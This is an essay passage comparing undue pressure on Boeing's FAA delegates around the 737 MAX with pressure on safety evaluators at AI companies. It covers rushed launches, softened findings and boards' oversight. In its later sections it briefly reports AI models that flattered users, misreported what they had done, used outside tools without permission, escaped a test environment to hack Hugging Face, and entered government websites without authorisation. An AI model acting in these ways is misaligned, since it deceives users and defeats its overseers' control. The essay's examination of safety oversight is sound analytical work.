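FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the February 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered, explains the legal position of delegates at Boeing. While making a finding, a delegate is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give her enough authority to do this work and keep her other duties and any interference from affecting it. The industry calls such interference undue pressure. But Boeing pays her salary and decides on her promotions, and when she is not acting as a delegate, she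 may work on the same projects as the people whose documents she approves.

### What 520 delegates reported in 2016

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic staff wrote the report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The evidence included an internal survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX.

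More than 520 delegates took part, and 39 per cent of them, about 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure, four in five of them more than once. Delegates named heavy workload and the schedule as causes. They also mentioned the confusion of serving as both Boeing's technical expert on a subject and the FAA's representative, since the same person might help develop a proposal and then have to approve it.

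The survey also found that 29 per cent, or roughly 150 people, were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure, although more than 80 per cent were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with it. When members of the House asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 per cent, he replied that 97 per cent understood the process for reporting undue pressure. People can know how to report pressure and still fear the consequences, so a company that measures only whether staff know the procedure will not detect that fear.

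The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about the MAX. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that it covered people working on a range of airliners and that the committee received it from an individual, not from Boeing. The survey measured delegates' perceptions, so it cannot show how often managers actually interfered, let alone whether any delegate approved something she should have refused.

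People who had felt pressure may also have been keener to answer. Boeing sent its later surveys to about 1,000 delegates. If it did the same in 2016, nearly half did not reply, and the true share who had perceived pressure could be anywhere from 20 per cent (200 delegates), if none of the non-respondents had, to 68 per cent, if all of them had.

Boeing planned several changes in response to the results, according to slides in a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020). It would define undue pressure better, use training scenarios based on real cases, make the escalation process firmer, and track each complaint in software. It also intended to let anyone submit a concern and to abolish the "watch item" category, so that each complaint would be investigated to determine whether it needed action. Abolishing the category was sensible because complaints could linger in this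 amber status. However, the new process and software were not due until the second quarter of 2017, after the FAA had certified the MAX in March.

### Countdown clocks and a rejected instrument

Boeing's managers deliberately displayed the schedule that the delegates complained about. In 2012 the company installed countdown clocks for the MAX in a conference room where senior managers held technical reviews. One counted down to the day workers would first power on the aircraft, and another to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that he wanted the clocks to generate excitement. He also recalled a motto about "the value of a day", but said his team had to be thorough. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said the clock kept everyone on schedule.

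Park, Im and Keil found that a deadline can encourage warnings, but a clock that counts down to a celebration is more likely to make people think a warning would spoil it. Nobody has linked either clock to a particular finding, so the clocks are evidence of the managers' priorities, not of any effect on the delegates.

The record is more specific for one rejected safety feature, synthetic airspeed, although cost and training mattered more in that case than the deadline. An aircraft normally measures its airspeed with small tubes on the nose, which can fail. Synthetic airspeed estimates it from other data, and Boeing's 787 already had the feature. In February 2013, a Boeing pilot warned in an email that making it standard on the 737 MAX would probably jeopardise the programme's directive on training. Boeing wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training,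 which airlines would have had to pay for.

A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended the system for the 737 as one of eight changes to prevent pilots from losing control. It listed accidents and other loss-of-control events that had killed 1,493 people aboard various Boeing aircraft from 2002 to 2011. An engineer later complained that he and others had raised the idea three times and that managers had rejected it because of cost and training. In a letter to a Senate committee, he wrote that his manager had told him in 2015 that people would have to die before Boeing changed things. He also wrote that fear of retaliation was high despite the company's official assurances.

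Boeing's leaders may have been entitled to reject the proposal. Leverkuhn said he had never heard of it until the press reported it. He said the company had a very detailed process for design changes and sometimes turned them down because of schedule, cost or a lack of need. Proposing a new feature is different from finding that an existing one is unsafe, and every aircraft leaves out something that might have helped. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots recognized the sensor failure without the system, but their aircraft still crashed.

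Still, if Leverkuhn's memory is right, the head of the programme never learned of a proposal that engineers had tied to nearly 1,500 deaths, because people below him had already judged that it conflicted with his targets.

### Warnings about the 737 MAX that had no effect

MCAS, the software at the centre of both crashes, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In June 2016 Boeing engineers asked what would happen if this sensor gave false readings, and whether pilots would struggle if the software kept activating. The committee found that their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not deal with them adequately. The warning therefore stalled among engineers before any executive could soften it. The committee also concluded that Teal approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

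Boeing redesigned MCAS to act more strongly and did not repeat several tests afterward. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the agency did not get a full picture of how the system worked until January 2019, after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents describing the changes, as Reuters reported in *FAA employees report industry pressure, question agency safety push*. Even a delegate or regulator under no pressure would have missed a danger that nobody had described to them. Independence protects the judgement of the people who sign off safety, but it does not ensure that the company gives them the information they need.

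Edward Pierson was a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX, and he had served 30 years in the navy and its reserves. On 9 June 2018, with output rising from 47 aircraft a month to 52, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. He wrote that the workforce was exhausted, that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass procedures, and that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory. He recommended temporarily halting production.

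Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he was trying to make sure people took time off. The two men met more than five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the navy would stop in such conditions, and that Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production kept rising, and Pierson retired early in August.

After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg, then to Boeing's lawyers, and on 19 February 2019 to every member of the board. One of the lawyers spoke to him, but no director replied. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after his letter to the board.

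Muilenburg told the House that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him. Pierson denies that anyone reported back. Muilenburg also confirmed that Boeing had not reduced the production rate in response. The committee acknowledged that it had no evidence linking the factory's problems to either crash, so Pierson's case does not show that a pause would have saved anyone. His warning is useful as an example because it passed through so few people. Campbell read it in Pierson's own words and overruled him by deciding against a pause.

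The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At 52 aircraft a month, a one-month pause in production would have delayed $624 million to $780 million in profit. A factory manager who honestly reported red had to argue for a pause despite that delay, with no documented accident to support the case.

### When the regulator's managers agreed with Boeing

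Delegates can in principle turn to the FAA when their employer pressures them, but the FAA's own specialists were also sometimes overruled.

One dispute concerned the MAX's rudder, which turns the nose left or right. Pilots controlled it through a single loop of cable, and fragments from an exploding engine could cut it during take-off. Regulations required Boeing to minimise this danger as far as practical. FAA managers accepted Boeing's view that it had done so, and somebody reported the matter through the agency's safety review programme. In November 2016 the programme convened a panel of specialists, who concluded that at least two alternative designs still looked practical and that Boeing had not given good enough reasons for rejecting them.

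In a written answer to its critics, included in the record published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA said that further changes seemed impractical "at this late point" in the programme. It added that the risk would be no worse than on the previous 737, that Boeing had strengthened the surrounding structure, and that it had recently treated a similar Airbus the same way. These are serious arguments. But if a rule requires only what is practical, and less is practical as the deadline approaches, then the safety standard falls over time and a company can pass by raising a problem late. The invented AI company did much the same when it postponed its biology study until after the launch.

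A disagreement over lightning protection on the 787 is harder to interpret. On 22 February 2019, the FAA's Boeing office rejected two safety documents because they left some vulnerable features out of a calculation. Boeing appealed three days later and met with the office two days after that. On 1 March, the office accepted Boeing's position, explaining that the wording of its own guidance supported Boeing's method, which both sides had used since the aircraft's original certification. Boeing may have been right, and a good regulator sometimes changes its mind, but the letters don't show whether Boeing persuaded the office or pressured it into agreeing.

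In 2024 the FAA's expert panel heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegates and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either. The panel did not publish details or the number of cases. If such agreements were common, a delegate who resisted her employer would have had little reason to expect support from the regulator.

The inspector general found in a 2015 audit that the FAA decided how many staff to assign to overseeing each company without considering the company's size or the complexity of its projects. The FAA became more active after the crashes. It opened formal investigations into possible violations in Boeing's delegation programme in June 2019 and March 2020, according to the inspector general's account, cited in a July 2020 letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

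In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on delegates at its 787 factory in South Carolina. That is about a tenth of what Moody's estimated it earned on one MAX. Johnson, Schwab and Koval found that such protections need strong penalties, and a fine of this size is hardly one. Boeing probably took more notice in 2022, when the FAA renewed the company's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five.

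### What Boeing's reorganisation changed

At the 2019 hearing, Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that the company trained its managers in how to treat delegates, and that the FAA had audited this and agreed with the company's actions. Muilenburg acknowledged competitive pressure but said it never took priority over safety. When the FAA later opened a broad review of complaints from delegates, Boeing replied that managers must show delegates the same deference they show the regulator, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*.

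The company also changed its structure. In 2021 it separated the management of the delegates from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for them. Under the certification reform law that Congress passed in 2020, each delegate also gained a named contact at the FAA. Boeing's surveys suggest that conditions improved:

| Survey | Delegates who answered | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting it |
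|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | About 600 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | About 710 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The later figures come from Aviation Week, which warns against comparing them closely. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, but an outside firm, Integrity Lab, ran the 2022 survey and worked with the FAA on the questions. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives a different figure for 2019, 44 per cent. A drop from 40 to 14 per cent is too large to dismiss, but the new structure may not have caused it. Two crashes and a congressional investigation would have made most managers more careful for a while. In 2022, 49 per cent of delegates thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and 45 per cent saw no change.

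Fear of retaliation fell much less than interference did. By 2022 about 170 delegates worried about retaliation, but only about 100 had perceived any interference. Some of the worried delegates may have been remembering earlier years. Another explanation, according to the expert panel's report, is that Boeing had reduced the interference without removing managers' power to punish.

The panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA between March 2023 and February 2024, and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing was telling staff clearly that delegates were independent. But it found several openings that remained:

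- Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs, meaning sends home without pay when work is short.
- A delegate's ordinary supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of how well she did her work for the FAA.
- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure.
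- Some delegates who raised concerns about interference said that their managers then treated them differently or moved them to other work without their asking.
- A manager might have to investigate a safety report that came from within his own chain of command.

The first two matter most for anyone designing a protection. Boeing had changed the delegates' place on its organisation chart, but it had made less change to who could lower their pay. The Gujarat auditors' formal independence had the same weakness.

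Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting system, and preferred to report concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded or resolved these concerns. A large share of Boeing's warnings may therefore have gone unrecorded, leaving the company unable to count them or notice when the same one recurred.

Boeing's executives had only a small financial incentive to care about these reports. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual incentive award for 2022. The company's long-term incentive plan also required them to complete a training course on safety management.

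The panel relied mostly on interviews and did not say how many people had described retaliation, so its findings show how a manager could punish a delegate but not how often it happened. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which might have made them guarded. When the panel asked for figures on whether Boeing's reforms were working, the company supplied none, and the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring this.

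Two months after the panel reported, Boeing's engineering union accused the company of retaliating in one of these ways. SPEEA (2024) said that two engineers received identical negative performance reviews after checking their colleagues' work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing uses such reviews to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs. This account comes from the union that represented the engineers in the dispute, and the identical wording could have an innocent cause, such as a manager copying text. But if the allegation is true, it shows why retaliation is hard to prove. A poor review is an ordinary event, and a manager can nearly always find a reason for one.

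In January 2024, as the expert panel was finishing its work, a plug filling an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*). The experts had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, but wrote that the quality problems that became public during their review had increased their concern. That September, the FAA accepted all 53 of their recommendations, 44 addressed to Boeing alone, and said in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking each one.

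More recent figures cover Boeing's whole workforce, not the delegates specifically. In a survey reported in 2025, only 42 per cent of employees had confidence in their senior leaders, and staff said they found it hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to Airways' *Boeing Employee Survey Mixed Results*. Boeing promises a survey every year in *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), which quotes Stephanie Pope, the head of its airliner division, as saying that culture change takes time but that the company would "not be patient for action". A general survey cannot show whether the people who sign safety findings feel freer to refuse. To show that, Boeing would have to publish the delegates' answers separately, as it partly did in 2022.

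### Delegates and AI evaluators

AI evaluators and Boeing delegates face the same basic difficulty: the company whose launch they judge also pays their salaries. They may also have helped build what they are checking. Boeing's delegates described this position as confusing, and an AI evaluator is in it too if she advises on a safeguard's design in March and tests it in May.

But the delegate acts for the FAA and applies rules that Boeing did not write, and the FAA can fine Boeing for interfering with her. Most importantly, Boeing cannot get its certificate without a finding of compliance. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against its evaluators' advice, under rules that the company can revise.

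Undue pressure might be more common among AI evaluators than among delegates, 39 per cent of whom perceived it, because evaluators have no regulator behind them. But managers may also have less reason to press evaluators. A Boeing manager who wants to go ahead must get the delegate to change her mind, find another delegate or persuade the FAA, whereas a manager at an AI company can leave the evaluator's finding as it is and ask somebody senior to overrule it. Managers would have more reason to press an evaluator who could veto a launch, so she would need stronger protection of her pay and career than one who only advises.

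An AI company could ask its evaluators, as Boeing asked its delegates, whether anyone has put undue pressure on them and whether they fear the consequences of saying so. With 1,000 delegates, Boeing could keep individual answers anonymous, but in a safety team of 20 a manager could often guess who had complained. Someone outside the company would therefore have to collect the answers, probably from several AI companies at once, and publish only the combined figures.

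## Launch deadlines and softened findings: accounts from AI companies

Most of what the public knows about disputed launches at AI companies comes from staff who talk to journalists or resign openly, and from the companies' replies. Lawyers have searched OpenAI's files, but they have not published a full report like the one on Wells Fargo.

These accounts are fairly good evidence of pressure, because employees who felt rushed can report that first-hand. They are weaker evidence that findings were softened, because readers seldom have the evaluator's version to compare with the one that reached the decision-makers. The accounts also lean towards failures, since people have little reason to contact a newspaper when an evaluator asks for more time and gets it.

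### Claude and Bard

Anthropic had a working version of its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company wanted to do more safety testing and feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so waiting probably put Anthropic at a considerable disadvantage. Outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic chose to describe it. The company has not linked the delay to a particular test result, so it may have acted out of general caution rather than in response to a red status.

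Google was hurrying to release its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Two employees who reviewed its AI products recommended against the release, according to the New York Times. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, who ran the reviewing group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release it. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. Google released Bard that month.

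If the anonymous account is right, this is the closest known parallel to the invented launch, in which the summary left out the evaluator's view that the release should wait. Gennai disputed that she had made the risks look milder, and only comparing the two versions of the document could settle that. Her other point was about the reviewers' job. Google could have avoided that argument by deciding before the review whether reviewers were allowed to recommend a delay.

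### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that the safety team had squeezed its tests into about a week. Fortune put the time at nine days. An anonymous employee complained, in a remark reproduced on the site techyes, that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

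OpenAI answered that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

These statements are compatible, because a team can finish a fixed list of tests in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. Companies book parties in advance for ordinary reasons, but a tester who has been invited knows what result everyone is hoping for.

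That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the first results had rested on incomplete data, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's August safety report rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as marginally "medium", and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating. If both accounts describe the same result, the rush may have produced a wrong rating without changing the decision to release. But nobody could have known that before the launch, and the next error could have been larger.

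Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same week that the company announced GPT-4o. He complained that safety had lost out to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His criticism fits the testers' account, but it was about the company's priorities over several years, not a particular test.

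Resignations on their own are weak evidence of launch pressure. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024, and *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described his exit as one of a series. But Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he could have left for those reasons even if the company never rushed its testing.

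### Testing time in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. If so, GPT-4 might well have looked safe after less than a week of testing.

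OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up its evaluations and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation reasonably explains part of the cut, but it helps least with the capabilities that took two months to find, because a company can automate only tests that somebody has already thought of.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help, made a milder version of the complaint under its own name. It wrote in its published evaluation of o3 that it had done the work in a relatively short time. Claims from named testers are easier to check than anonymous ones, but named testers may also be more careful not to offend a company whose next model they hope to see early.

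The best evidence from that spring came from OpenAI. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later explained that automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It launched the update anyway, withdrew it within days and admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision.

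According to OpenAI, its testers' concern reached the people deciding on the launch, who overruled it because the figures were favourable. This account is more credible than most because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a warning it had ignored. An evaluator who has only an impression to report is in a weak position when the figures are favourable, even if nobody softens her words. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the figures looked good.

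Elsewhere, the public evidence is mostly about safety reports published after launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report in August. Both companies evidently launched without waiting to publish their reports, though they may have finished their tests beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta employees had warned that the company's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with teenagers. Meta called the newspaper's own tests of the chatbots manufactured, but tightened its controls.

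In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). They included Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a letter that the world was in peril. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both within the company and in himself. That suggests some kind of pressure, but he did not tie it to a launch or a finding.

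### Astra and the pause that came before the rating

OpenAI paused some of its work on a model called Astra in August 2026. More than three weeks later, it rated the model Critical, the highest level in its safety framework.

Li (2026) reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, that a few days of tests had shown large advances in the coding and hacking skills of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI said it could not rule out critical capabilities. It kept testing the model but stopped any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

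On 18 August, when the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the threshold. ABC News reported a pause in training the same day in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI announced the formal rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at this level.

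OpenAI acted without requiring the evaluators to prove that Astra was over the limit. It treated their doubt as enough for a red status, which managers at NASA and Thiokol had failed to do with engineers' doubts the night before Challenger's launch.

Conditions for an honest report were unusually good. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which provides tools for AI developers. Everyone at OpenAI therefore knew that this kind of harm was possible and that outsiders could trace it to the company. The invented evaluator, by contrast, faced only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would trace harm to her. An evaluator who reported a biological danger in the same month would have had no recent disaster to point to.

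The delay was also short. OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 4 September, when *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the launch. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. Restricting part of a model gives managers a middle option between full release and delay. This probably makes a red status easier to report, because the evaluator is asking for less. Restrictions could also become the standard way to avoid a delay, so somebody has to test whether they work.

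OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the same time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. If that applied to all of a $100 million training run, the company would pay another $20 million. A company that only wanted to look careful could have found something cheaper. But changing the rules while a model is close to a limit also gives a company the chance to loosen them, and an outsider would have to compare the old and new versions line by line to find out whether it had.

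OpenAI has not published the evaluators' first reports on Astra, so it is unclear whether someone proposed an amber status before the company decided on a pause or the finding went directly to senior leadership. Most of the account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in appearing cautious after the Hugging Face breach, though it is very unlikely to have invented the delay.

### A cancelled October launch

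OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the launch because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

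News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, and Zeff wrote that the company would work on the safety of future models instead. Cancellation therefore seems the better description. It is also the more impressive decision, since managers who postpone a launch can still expect to get their product later.

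This is the clearest public case of a red status stopping a launch at an AI company. The planned launch date and the product's obvious commercial value both put pressure on the evaluators. Their findings were also partly a matter of judgement, because people can disagree about when a model should have asked for permission. The comparison with the previous model may have helped, because a manager can argue for a long time about whether a level of deception is "high" but will find it harder to explain why a new model should deceive users more than the one it replaces.

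The timing also helped. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. An executive who overruled the researchers then would have taken the greater career risk. The case shows that a red status can stand despite a deadline when the chief executive wants caution. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary month, when a rival has just released something better and nothing has gone wrong recently.

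It is unclear how the warning was passed on within the company. Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI has not said who first asked for it, whether product managers objected, or what has since happened to the researchers who raised the concerns. Tracking those researchers' pay and promotions over the next two years would reveal more than the announcement does about whether blocking a launch hurts their careers.

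### The man who wrote the launch reports

Five days after news of the cancelled launch, David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

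Robinson's main argument concerns what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. The company needs some failures to learn from, which is tolerable while each one is small enough to repair, but Robinson thinks this period is over.

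There is a serious case for OpenAI's method. No laboratory test can anticipate everything millions of users will try. A company that waited for complete evidence would never release anything, and might get its first real surprise from a much more powerful system. The disagreement is about whether the next failure will still be small enough to repair. The Hugging Face breach does not settle this. It was serious, but the company survived it and tightened its controls.

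Iterative deployment also makes a red status seem harder to justify. If a company expects to fix faults after release, an evaluator who wants one fixed beforehand looks unreasonable, and amber becomes the natural rating for almost any fault. Her manager can soften her finding in good faith because he believes the fault will be fixed later.

Robinson also complained that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives a longer account, but it is sensational and needs careful reading. It reports that Robinson wrote that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. It also reports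 that he wanted AI companies to borrow methods from those industries, and to develop ways of making models choose safely when nobody is watching before building much stronger ones.

新智元 also reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not stop the run. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If the account is accurate, removing the incentives to keep quiet would not have helped, because the warning came from software and no manager reworded it. The company needed a rule that the alarm itself would stop the run, or a person on duty with the authority to stop it.

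OpenAI responded to the essay by saying that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had recently cancelled a launch and paused some training, which partly supports this claim. Robinson could still be right about the culture, because a company can take both of those steps and still rush at other times.

Some readers online doubted Robinson's motives and wanted departing AI staff to disclose how much company stock they had sold. J. Nathan Matias, who knows Robinson, described him as principled and pragmatic and took the resignation as a sign that the problem had become too deep to solve from inside (Matias, 2026). Neither view establishes whether what Robinson wrote is accurate. His experience makes him a strong witness to the pace of work, but his complaint is about haste and lack of expertise, not about managers altering his team's findings. Bot Mutiny found no reported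 link between his departure and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shortly before.

Robinson, who had written some of the rules himself, thought the problem went deeper than specific rules or new laws. Boeing's experience partly supports him, since many of its delegates still feared retaliation after the company reorganised them. Yet culture is hard to change on request, whereas a company can decide this week to set a minimum length for every safety test, and a tester can cite that rule in a meeting where everyone else wants to ship.

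### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, according to his biographer, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

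At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Hagey reported that OpenAI's independent directors learned this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed to the New York Times that it had used an early version, and said that the safety board had approved the test afterwards.

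These episodes are better evidence than most accounts of launch pressure, because in each one the directors could check what they had heard against other evidence. The episodes do not establish why the two differed. Altman may have misunderstood the status of the approvals or misled the directors. A missing approval also does not mean the product was dangerous.

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and he returned within a week. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not know how well those processes worked.

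OpenAI's main answer was an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The company announced in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. This explains why the directors acted, but does not settle whether what they had heard about safety was accurate. The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker article. Outsiders have only the company's announcement and the former directors' recollections, whereas the inquiries into Wells Fargo and the Commonwealth Bank let readers compare what directors had asked for with what they received.

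Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board in 2023, gave sworn testimony in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The New Yorker later published more details of his memos. Sutskever also testified that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. His testimony is firm evidence of what he gave the directors, but weaker evidence of the events he described, including those concerning safety reviews.

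In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to Leike's team. The team received only 1 to 2 per cent, some of it on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's article. A board could have checked this figure. A team with a twentieth to a tenth of its promised computing power will find fewer problems, so its managers will have fewer warnings to soften. Directors who see only the findings would not notice this unless they asked how much of the planned work the team had been able to do.

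Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, according to 新智元. He could probably read an evaluator's report unaided and will be harder to reassure with a two-sentence summary, but he can question only the reports he knows about. Toner discovered the missing approvals because she asked for the documents, and the directors heard about the test in India because an employee happened to catch one of them on the way out. If the company sent every red report to the committee in its author's own words, the directors would not have to rely on asking the right question or running into an employee by chance.

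## Pay, equity and dismissal: accounts from AI companies

An employee who raises a concern with a director may be risking her job, and at an AI company losing that job can cost her far more than her salary. AI companies usually pay research staff, including safety researchers, partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights whose value rises and falls with the company's. A new employee is typically promised a block of shares, which she receives in instalments ("vests") over about four years. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

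An employee who wants to sell vested shares in a private company usually has to wait for the company to arrange a sale, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold the sale, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

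A stock-market listing weakens this control, because staff can eventually sell to anyone. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described OpenAI as preparing for a listing that August. Staff normally have to wait some months after a listing before selling. Until then, a red status that lowered the share price would cost every colleague money, including those with no connection to the launch.

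An evaluator's equity depends much less directly on a launch than a shipping bonus does. The employees who described rushed launches at OpenAI and Google complained about short testing times and a rewritten document, not about bonuses or performance reviews tied to the launch date. Their accounts therefore give no evidence that either company pays or rates evaluators for shipping.

### What a delay or a dismissal could cost

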